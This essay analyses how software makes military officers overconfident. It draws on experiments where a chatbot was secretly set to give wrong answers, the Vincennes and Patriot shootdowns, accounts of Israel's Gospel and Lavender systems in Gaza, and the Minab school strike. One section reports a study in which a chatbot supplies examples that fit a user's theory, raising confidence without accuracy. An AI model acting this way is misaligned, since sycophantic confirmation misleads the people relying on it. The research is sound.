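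*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most useful data because the researchers controlled when the AI was wrong. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered short puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. Shaw thinks people surrender to AI partly because it "carries few markers of doubt" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

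In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Average confidence was 77% among people with access to the chatbot and 65% among those without. Confidence did not fall significantly for people who had received more wrong answers.

Access to the chatbot improved people's results overall, and most of the overconfidence was present without it. People without access got 46% of the questions right and were overconfident by about 20 points. If half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access got about 51% right and were overconfident by about 26 points.

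The third experiment provides more detail because people rated their confidence after every question. The chatbot figures include people who had access to the chatbot but chose not to use it.

| Question | Mean confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 77.5% | 52.7% | About 25 points |
| Chatbot had the right answer | About 82% | 74.4% | About 8 points |
| Chatbot had the wrong answer | About 82% | 37.7% | About 44 points |

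People with the chatbot were overconfident by about 26 points when averaged over right and wrong answers, hardly more than without it. But their overconfidence was now concentrated in the questions the chatbot got wrong, and they could not tell from how certain they felt which questions those were.

A better chatbot would not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose it were right 90% of the time and people's confidence stayed at 82%. They would get about 71% of the questions right and be overconfident by about 11 points, which is much better than working alone. But when the chatbot was wrong, they would still be overconfident by about 44 points. The average matters to an army deciding whether to buy the software, but when the software misidentifies a building, the people inside are at risk from the 44-point gap.

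Shaw and Nave reduced surrender, but did not eliminate it, by paying people for correct answers and telling them after each question whether they had been right. People then rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% without the payment and feedback. Because the experiment combined the two, it cannot show which helped. Targeting staff seldom get feedback like this, since it may take weeks to find out what was in a building, and sometimes no one ever does.

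Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes the finding as showing that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The confidence ratings suggest that they do not know, because people were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Warning officers not to follow advice they know to be bad would therefore not address the problem. Defense One also found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them.

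It is uncertain whether officers would respond as these civilians did. The officials Friedman studied were about as overconfident as the public, which suggests they would. But the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, so some military groups may defer to AI less. An experimenter could test this fairly cheaply by giving officers target folders instead of puzzles and asking how sure they were of each decision.

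### Four routes to unwarranted certainty

Software could make an officer too certain in at least four ways. The officer may treat several sources as independent when they share one database, read too much into a precise-looking score, believe the system checks things it does not check, or relax after a long run of success. No experiment has measured any of these in officers using a targeting system. Civilian experiments come closest to testing the problem of shared sources, and officers and cadets have provided some indirect evidence about the effect of precise-looking scores. The other two are mostly inferences.

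Analysts can become too certain if they count sources that repeat the same database entry as separate evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a warehouse holds rockets, or odds of 1 to 1. A report arrives that is three times as likely if the rockets are there as if they are not. This should triple the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Two more reports of the same quality, each from an independent source, would raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if a map marker, a language model's summary and a note in the folder all come from the same old database entry, the analyst has only one report and should stay at 75%. Analysts may not easily see on Maven's single map which sources repeat each other.

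Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly logical person becomes overconfident if they mistake dependent evidence for independent evidence. In their model, a person tells a chatbot their theory, and the chatbot supplies examples that fit it. The person treats each example as independent support and becomes steadily more certain, but on average people get no closer to the truth.

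In one experiment, 557 civilians had to guess a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Among people who got further examples from GPT-5.1, which had no special instructions about which examples to choose, 6% found the rule, and average confidence rose by five points. Among people who got random sets of even numbers, 30% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points because the examples kept contradicting their guesses.

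This is direct evidence that a chatbot can make people feel certain without giving them knowledge, at least in an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake. The most similar case in targeting is an analyst asking a language model to look for signs that a warehouse holds rockets. A shared database is a little different because its entries do not change to suit what the analyst believes, but an analyst using one can still make the same mistake of counting the same information twice. It is unknown how often targeting staff do this.

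A figure of 94% beside a warehouse may only be the software's score for how likely it is that a photograph shows a truck. An officer could easily read it as a 94% chance that the building holds rockets. Even for trucks, the score may not match how often the software is right.

Lushenko's officers put more trust in systems described as more precise, and the West Point cadets paid more attention to a teammate with extensive testing. Both results suggest that soldiers respond to claims about quality that they cannot check, but neither shows that a number on a screen makes them too sure of a particular target. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a more relevant experiment, in which people judged which colour of dot was most common, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own answer and confidence. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right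 answers from its wrong ones to study how an informative rating improves decisions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of precise-looking numbers. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute that the army still needs experiments on how scores, ranked lists and coloured indicators affect soldiers' decisions.

Officers may rely on checks that nobody made. An officer who gets no warning from the no-strike list may conclude that there is no clinic nearby, when the list may be out of date. Hay argues that when answers arrive quickly, people assume the machine has vetted them. He cites NASA experiments in which aircrews with electronic checklists followed wrong prompts more often than crews with paper ones and talked less before deciding. Those crews may have believed that the checklist had verified its prompts, but they may also have been saving effort.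 The report that staff expected Maven to catch errors before the Minab strike is more direct evidence, though it concerns a single case. Armies could measure this misunderstanding with a short quiz on which checks a system performs.

Weeks of good advice from an AI could make officers too certain. Shaw and Nave's experiments cannot show whether this happens, because their chatbot was wrong about half the time. The earlier finding that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems makes it plausible, but that finding is about people's behavior, not how certain they feel.

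A good run justifies only limited extra confidence. If a system gets 200 targets right in a row, and each target carries the same chance of error, that chance could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 1,000 targets a day, this would mean up to about 15 mistakes a day. This estimate holds only if conditions stay the same and somebody checked all 200 targets. Officers may count a strike as a success because nobody reported a problem, even when no one examined the building afterwards.

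## Air defence errors before modern AI: USS Vincennes and Patriot

In a few air defence accidents, investigators could compare, second by second, what a crew believed with what its equipment recorded. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, although the ship's computers held data that should have made the crew hesitate. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly jets and killed three aircrew after Patriot's software classified the jets as missiles. Neither the ship's computers nor Patriot used machine learning, but like newer decision-support systems, both combined sensor readings and showed people possible targets.

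### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined radar, computers and weapons controls.

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which military and civilian aircraft shared. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from there 27 minutes late, bound for Dubai and heading almost straight towards the ship. As the airliner approached, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off desks in the command centre.

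An aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code. Both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Throughout its flight, the airliner sent Mode III code 6760, which the control tower had assigned.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded (distance in nautical miles) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet, 47 miles away | An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
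| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles | The identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | The ship reported an F-14 to headquarters, and one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Captain Will Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Soon afterwards, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
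| 06:54 | 12,370 feet, 12 miles | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles | The first missile hit |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat from the air. The aircraft had not responded to repeated radio warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to be listening to the emergency frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

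The Mode II code probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his device kept picking up signals from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds because its setting had to be moved by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. Another crew member then labelled the airliner's symbol "F-14" on a large screen in front of the senior officers.

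The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the aircraft never descended before the missile hit. The petty officer may have confused the aircraft's distance with its altitude. Navy medical experts suggested that he was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously made the evidence fit that belief.

The large screens could not show altitude. The captain's air-warfare adviser had it on a console in front of him but did not check. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently.

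Several of the crew later remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when they fired, but Aegis recorded that altitude about 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreckage was falling. Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

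### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Later writers have overstated the abilities of the ship's computers. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET paper, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. They cite Tingle's article *The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (2018) rather than the inquiry. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim, citing the CSET paper, and say the crew rejected the correct output. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

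The inquiry supports the part about the aircraft ascending. But Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. Only the crew had identified this one, first as "unknown assumed enemy" and then as "F-14".

Aegis had the correct altitude, course and transponder code, and a person could have inferred from them that the aircraft was probably an airliner. They could not have been certain, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III codes and sometimes followed civilian routes. Still, Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

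The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion. Aegis made no recommendation about the aircraft's identity for the crew to reject, and the adviser never looked at the altitude reading, so he could not have decided against it. The mistake also began with too much faith in equipment, when the supervisor attributed a stray code to the airliner.

The crew of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and saw it climbing. Some of them thought it was a commercial flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. The available data could therefore support a less alarming interpretation, but the comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not in a gunfight.

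### The verdict on the Vincennes

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that no American sailor had been negligent or culpable. He said Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly low over a battle, and Crowe went further and gave Iran the principal responsibility. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. The inquiry did attribute the errors to the operators, but it excused them for making those errors.

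The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the false report of a descent probably did not settle the decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, and he criticised the air-warfare adviser for passing it on unchecked. He also issued an administrative censure. The defence secretary ordered him to withdraw it, according to a memorandum in another copy of the report released by the Department of Defense. The inquiry therefore led to no formal punishment.

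Commanders were treated leniently, given what the inquiry had found. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a new position beside him, leaving an inexperienced one to coordinate the ship's air defence, and Crist thought this had removed a second check on the information. A standing order applied the label "unknown assumed enemy" to every aircraft that took off from Iran. Crist had the order corrected, but neither he nor Fogarty held anyone responsible for it.

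Fogarty also judged the equipment more favourably than his recommendations suggest. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification device follow the selected aircraft automatically. Each change could have prevented one of the two main errors. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on such problems than Fogarty did, and uses both the Vincennes and Patriot to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

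### Two jets that Patriot classified as missiles

Patriot batteries went to Iraq in 2003 to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no general air defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

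Several safeguards had failed. Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves with a coded reply called Mode IV, but the Defense Science Board found that this system performed very poorly. The military already knew this from training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also had weak links to other radars, and sometimes to their own battalion headquarters, so a crew often had nobody to ask for a second opinion.

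Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds very safe. But the board's summary describes Patriots firing at only 11 targets, the nine missiles and the two jets:

2 / 11 ≈ 18%

Nearly one in five of the targets was therefore friendly. Better software alone might not have solved this, because even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms when nearly all the aircraft in the sky are friendly.

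### People in the loop

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the software picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made the automatic mode the default. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

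John Hawley, in a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), argues that a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is poorly trained. Major General Michael Vane also saw a problem with attention, describing a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic" (Breaking Defense, 2017). A crew has little chance to practise judgment when the software almost never needs correcting.

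The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025). The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a returning jet, and the Tornado's transponder was probably not working. These findings put more of the fault on the equipment and the commanders who set the procedures than on the Patriot crew. The board had no power to discipline American soldiers.

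Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss, but also that other systems might have prevented it had they worked. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if a working transponder would have saved the aircraft, automation was a necessary part of the accident but not enough by itself to cause it.

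The Defense Science Board blamed equipment and command. It found that Patriot's software, displays and operating rules were suited to a heavy missile attack, not to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It wanted crews to have more control, which would require new displays, training and rules. The board's public summary blames no individual and recommends no punishment, though its full report is classified. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita don't mention the Army punishing anyone either.

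### Two services, two habits

The CSET paper compares Patriot with Aegis because the two systems can do almost the same things. Both can leave identification to people, identify aircraft automatically, or fire without a human command. It attributes the difference in how crews used them to differences between the Army and the Navy.

By its account, the Army trained Patriot crews more through rote drills than through exercises in judgment. The system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence, and they learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and its training emphasised the sailors' responsibility.

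The evidence about the Army is fairly strong because the Defense Science Board independently found the same habit of trust. The evidence about the Navy is weaker. The CSET paper relies on a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired, so the manual cannot show what that crew had learned. The quoted passage also encourages suspicion of aircraft as much as of machines. It warns that identification equipment may fail, but it instructs sailors who are short of time and have no correct reply to assume that the aircraft is an enemy.

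Fogarty's report would have better supported the CSET argument, because it shows that relying on people was established practice, at least on that ship. Rogers did not usually read his own console because he thought his operators were better at it, and his adviser trusted colleagues over data.

Still, comparing two services with one set of accidents each cannot show that doctrine caused the difference, especially since their crews faced different problems. A ballistic missile may leave too little time for a person to help, so the Army had good reason to prefer automation when preparing for missile attacks. But it was wrong to keep the same habits when nearly everything overhead was friendly.

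### From minutes to hours

Staff who choose a warehouse from a target list usually have more time than Rogers did and are under less threat. If he had waited and the aircraft had been an F-14, his crew might have died, but an officer who asks for another photograph of a warehouse does not risk an attack from it. Hurry and fear therefore explain less when a planned strike goes wrong, and a commander has less excuse for skipping a check.

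A long queue of targets can create time pressure again. At 5,000 targets a day, the 20-person cell in the earlier example had less time for each target than Rogers had for his decision.

Some of the other causes do not depend on speed. The label "F-14" began as one sailor's mistake, but on the large screen it looked like information from the system itself. An old database entry can mislead people in the same way for years. The Mode II code may have been read correctly but from the wrong aircraft, just as a targeting folder can contain a genuine intercept about a different building.

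Patriot's problem with rare enemies also affects modern targeting software. Suppose software scans 10,000 buildings, of which 20 hold rockets. If it finds all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it adds about 100 buildings without rockets to the list, and only one proposed target in six is real. Staff who have hours to check the list can remove most of the 100, provided they have evidence that did not come from the same software.

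The remedies carry over less well to modern AI. Engineers could rewrite Patriot's classification rules once they knew which rule a friendly jet had matched. A system that learned from data may have no single rule to rewrite, so engineers may have to retrain it and then test it for new mistakes.

Investigators of a slow targeting process would also need different records. Aegis stored radar tracks and many operators' button presses, so Fogarty could show that the aircraft had been climbing. It did not store what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their displays, so Fogarty had to rely on their memories. For a target that staff reviewed over several weeks, the equivalent record would be a log of which images, notes and warnings each person opened before approving it.

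## Israeli soldiers' accounts of AI targeting in Gaza

The Israeli army has not published such a log for its war in Gaza, which began after Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Most of what outsiders know about its targeting software comes from soldiers who spoke to journalists, nearly always anonymously. They said that the systems produced targets much faster than analysts could, and that officers sometimes took about 20 seconds to approve bombing a person. The army says that its analysts, not its software, identify targets.

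Soldiers can describe how people departed from the written rules, which armies rarely admit. But each soldier saw only part of the war and could not know how common a practice was among hundreds of intelligence officers. A soldier who feels guilty may also exaggerate the machine's role to play down his own, and a proud one may exaggerate how well it worked.

Yuval Abraham, the Israeli journalist who first reported on Lavender, had some sources who thought they had taken part in crimes and wanted Israelis to know, and others who saw nothing wrong with what they had done, according to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*. In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he says he needs at least three people to confirm a claim when he has no documents. He also says that his investigations focus on exposing war crimes and that he leaves out most of what sources tell him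 in interviews, which can last six hours.

Israel's military censor reviews his articles before publication. In 2023, the censor blocked 613 articles across the Israeli press and interfered with more than 2,700. GIJN reports that both figures more than doubled in 2024. Readers cannot see what the censor removed, and the censor's approval does not mean an article is true.

### Gospel and the supply of targets

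Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that one of its algorithms looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank, the army's list of targets ready to strike.

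In the most quoted figure for Gospel's output, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas Gospel produced 100 a day. That would be a 730-fold increase over a full year. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, gave a lower estimate in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). He thought 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and Gospel 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is 50 to 120 times faster. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were sound.

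The number of strikes rose much less, as the totals in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* show.

| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | About 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | About 190 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | About 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | About 430 |

The army first used Gospel in the 2021 war, when it struck fewer targets a day than in 2012. The daily rate in 2023 was a little over twice the 2012 rate, and the army kept it up for much longer. Intelligence sources told +972 that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of worthwhile targets within three weeks. In 2023 Gospel refilled the target bank, and two people familiar with the operation told the Post that this let the bombing continue without a break. Their account supports Shereshevsky's argument that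 a shortage of targets used to restrain armies.

The fastest bombing came early, however, when the army still had targets from before the war. It struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day. Gospel may have helped find some of them since 2021. The army classed half of them as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. +972's sources said the army bombed these mainly to put pressure on civilians, while the air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. Israel had bombed such buildings in 2014, so Gospel did not introduce the practice.

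### What 10% of 37,000 means

Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to the Post, a person's score could rise because they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones or addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. Abraham says the army chose a threshold and treated anyone who scored above it as a militant.

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, based his report on six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people in the first weeks, and that the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. The Guardian (2024), which received their testimony before Abraham's report came out, quotes one officer who spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage" and did dozens a day. Often the only check was that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew that Lavender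 was wrong about 10% of the time:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people

If the other 33,300 were militants, Lavender had found more of them than the roughly 30,000 members Israel thought Hamas had. Islamic Jihad's fighters could explain the difference, but Lavender would still have found nearly every militant in Gaza while wrongly flagging fewer than one in 500 of the other two million or so people. That seems too accurate for software that relies on clues such as a new phone number. The true error rate may have been higher, or the army may have defined "militant" very broadly. Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the definition was loose and that Lavender applied it on a large scale. If so, the 10% counted as errors left out some people whom outsiders would call civilians.

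The 3,700 is also not a count of wrongful strikes, because the army had to find people before it could bomb them and did not strike everyone on the list. If it struck 10,000 of the 37,000, and the errors were spread evenly, about 1,000 of those targets would have been misidentified. Further checks would have removed some of them, though checking that a target was male would have removed only women. A strike could also go wrong after a correct identification, for example if the target had left the house.

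Above all, the 3,700 figure excludes everyone near the target. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the intended person and five civilians. If Lavender identifies every target correctly, 500 of the 600 dead are civilians, or 83%. If it misidentifies ten, 510 are civilians, or 85%.

An Israeli intelligence database also implies that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians, according to the +972 podcast. The match with the example does not show that each strike killed five civilians, since people died in many kinds of attack. But the civilian share of deaths can be very high even if every target is correctly identified, and in this example it depends far more on the number of bystanders killed than on Lavender's error rate.

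### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this account. In its response to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that when Gospel flags a building or other object for investigation, an analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. After a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm, a commander decides whether to strike. Under these rules, being listed in Lavender is never enough to make someone a target.

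Some of the disagreement is about wording. If a target means something an officer has approved, Gospel can suggest a building without "generating" a target, although Kochavi boasted that the machine produced 100 targets in a day. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute over Lavender is harder to explain as a difference in wording, because three people familiar with the systems told the Post that it does score people.

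The army's statement also mostly describes what its rules require, while the soldiers describe what people did, so both could be right. The army did make one claim about practice when it told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied only on Lavender. Superiors could have done that only if they knew, but a former senior military official told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm.

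This may also help reconcile the soldiers' accounts with the experiment on Israeli personnel, who were warier of strikes that software had proposed. Unlike the participants, some commanders in Gaza apparently did not know where a proposal came from.

### How long the reviews took

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and found that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target from Gospel or Lavender, longer than the 20-second figure suggests. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote and conclude there that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think officers' use of Lavender reflected Israel's rules of engagement, meaning the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

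They are probably right that the rules matter, but the Post's findings don't refute the officer who described 20-second checks. The army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and it cut this to one at the start of the war. The Post's sources said that some soldiers then attacked people without confirming the prediction at all, and that at times a target only had to be male. Twenty seconds may be a fair estimate of how long that officer spent checking whether the person was a militant, but it understates the total human effort behind a strike, because someone still had to find the person and estimate the civilian harm.

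The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Three officers said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. At least eight said the amount of checking varied between units. Some officers confirmed a person only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing.

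Seventeen of the newspaper's sources described the crude method the army used to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. But phone signals can miss people, because phones run out of power and children often have none. Families also crowd together in a war, so one building may be full while those around it are empty.

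A soldier told the Post that one version of this method gave a building a green light if occupancy was 25% or less, and a commander then decided whether to bomb. A building that once housed 100 people could get a green light with 25 people inside. Human Rights Watch (2024) also concluded that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Trust, orders or policy

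An officer might approve a target in 20 seconds because he trusts the machine, because he has orders to work at that pace, or because army policy tolerates the resulting errors. The soldiers' accounts contain some evidence for each explanation.

The London Review of Books reports that one of Abraham's sources had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism". The Guardian's fuller version shows that he was comparing the software with colleagues who, like him, had lost people on 7 October. He said the machine "did it coldly". His preference for software over grieving colleagues is not necessarily automation bias.

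Other accounts also suggest pressure to work fast. A soldier in the army's target division told +972, "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Five officers told the New York Times that superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a set number of targets each day.

Lack of time alone does not explain a 20-second check, however. Even 99 such checks would take only 33 minutes. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the army's target centre. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 hours a day in total. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 37,000 people would take 9,250 hours, or about four days. The soldiers had plenty of other work, and spending five hours on each person would take 77 days. The army could not have investigated everyone thoroughly in the first weeks, but it could have spent much more than 20 seconds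 on each person.

The evidence about army policy is the strongest, because it includes written orders that the New York Times checked with officers. On the first day of the war, the army let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even to hit the lowest-ranking fighters. The next day it allowed its strikes to endanger a total of 500 civilians a day, and two days later it removed that limit.

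The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, shows how much the rules mattered. When the army bombed his home in 2014, it phoned neighbours and fired a small warning projectile first, and nobody died. In October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing the house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby. The army had known who he was for at least nine years, so it did not need Lavender to identify him. This is only one case, but mistaken identity cannot explain the difference in deaths.

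The three explanations make different predictions, which army records could test.

| Reason for the quick approval | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Trust in the machine | Officers approve just as fast with no quota and time to spare, and overestimate the software's accuracy |
| Orders to work fast | Reviews get longer when quotas fall, even if the rules on evidence stay the same |
| Policy that tolerates errors | Reviews get longer when the rules demand more evidence, whatever officers think of the software |

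Units with the same tools made very different checks, which suggests that trust in the machine is not the whole explanation. This variation does not distinguish the effect of orders from that of policy, because a unit's commander could set both the pace and the standard of evidence.

The army also tightened some rules from November 2023, including by halving the number of civilians that officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. It dropped nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks of the war and fewer in the next eight months. The army was also trying to save ammunition, so the rules alone do not explain the decline.

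The bombing slowed even as the army used more commercial AI. The Associated Press (2025) found that the army's use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI peaked in March 2024, at nearly 200 times its prewar level. The heaviest bombing had been months earlier. Gospel and Lavender are separate systems, and their use may have followed a different pattern.

Policy and pressure therefore explain the quick approvals better than officers' trust in the software does. But the senior officers who set the policy could have trusted the software too much, even though an officer who followed a rule to accept Lavender's list may have had no automation bias. The Post describes years of argument inside Israeli intelligence over whether its leaders gave the software's predictions too much weight, and an internal audit that found some Arabic-language tools misinterpreted slang.

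Later research has not established how often each of these things happened. IEMed (2025), a yearbook from a Barcelona research institute, describes Gospel and Lavender as tools that combine intelligence to build target profiles, but it relies on the same investigative reports. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the soldiers' claims without access to the army's systems. The army's updated statement of October 2026 still gives no error rates, review times or refusal rates.

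Approval logs would help most if investigators could match them with the dates when quotas and rules changed. Investigators would also need to know who was in the buildings, and the army rarely tried to find out. Eleven officers told the New York Times that even the army's post-strike reviews seldom counted the civilians killed.

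## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Satellite images, videos and lists of names have established much of what happened. The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon has kept its inquiry secret and most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is by Bloomberg, which interviewed officials who took part in the inquiry. The Los Angeles Times published it as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

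### A school on file as a naval base

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls were added. Bloomberg dates the last of the new walls and entrances to 2017. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the school also had its own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

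The American target record did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the military's main database of possible targets. People briefed on the inquiry's early findings told The New York Times that the agency's coding still marked the building as military when the data reached US Central Command. Officers there used the old data to create the strike coordinates.

The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors flagged long-standing problems in 2020. The DIA had also never made Iran's navy a top priority, concentrating instead on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

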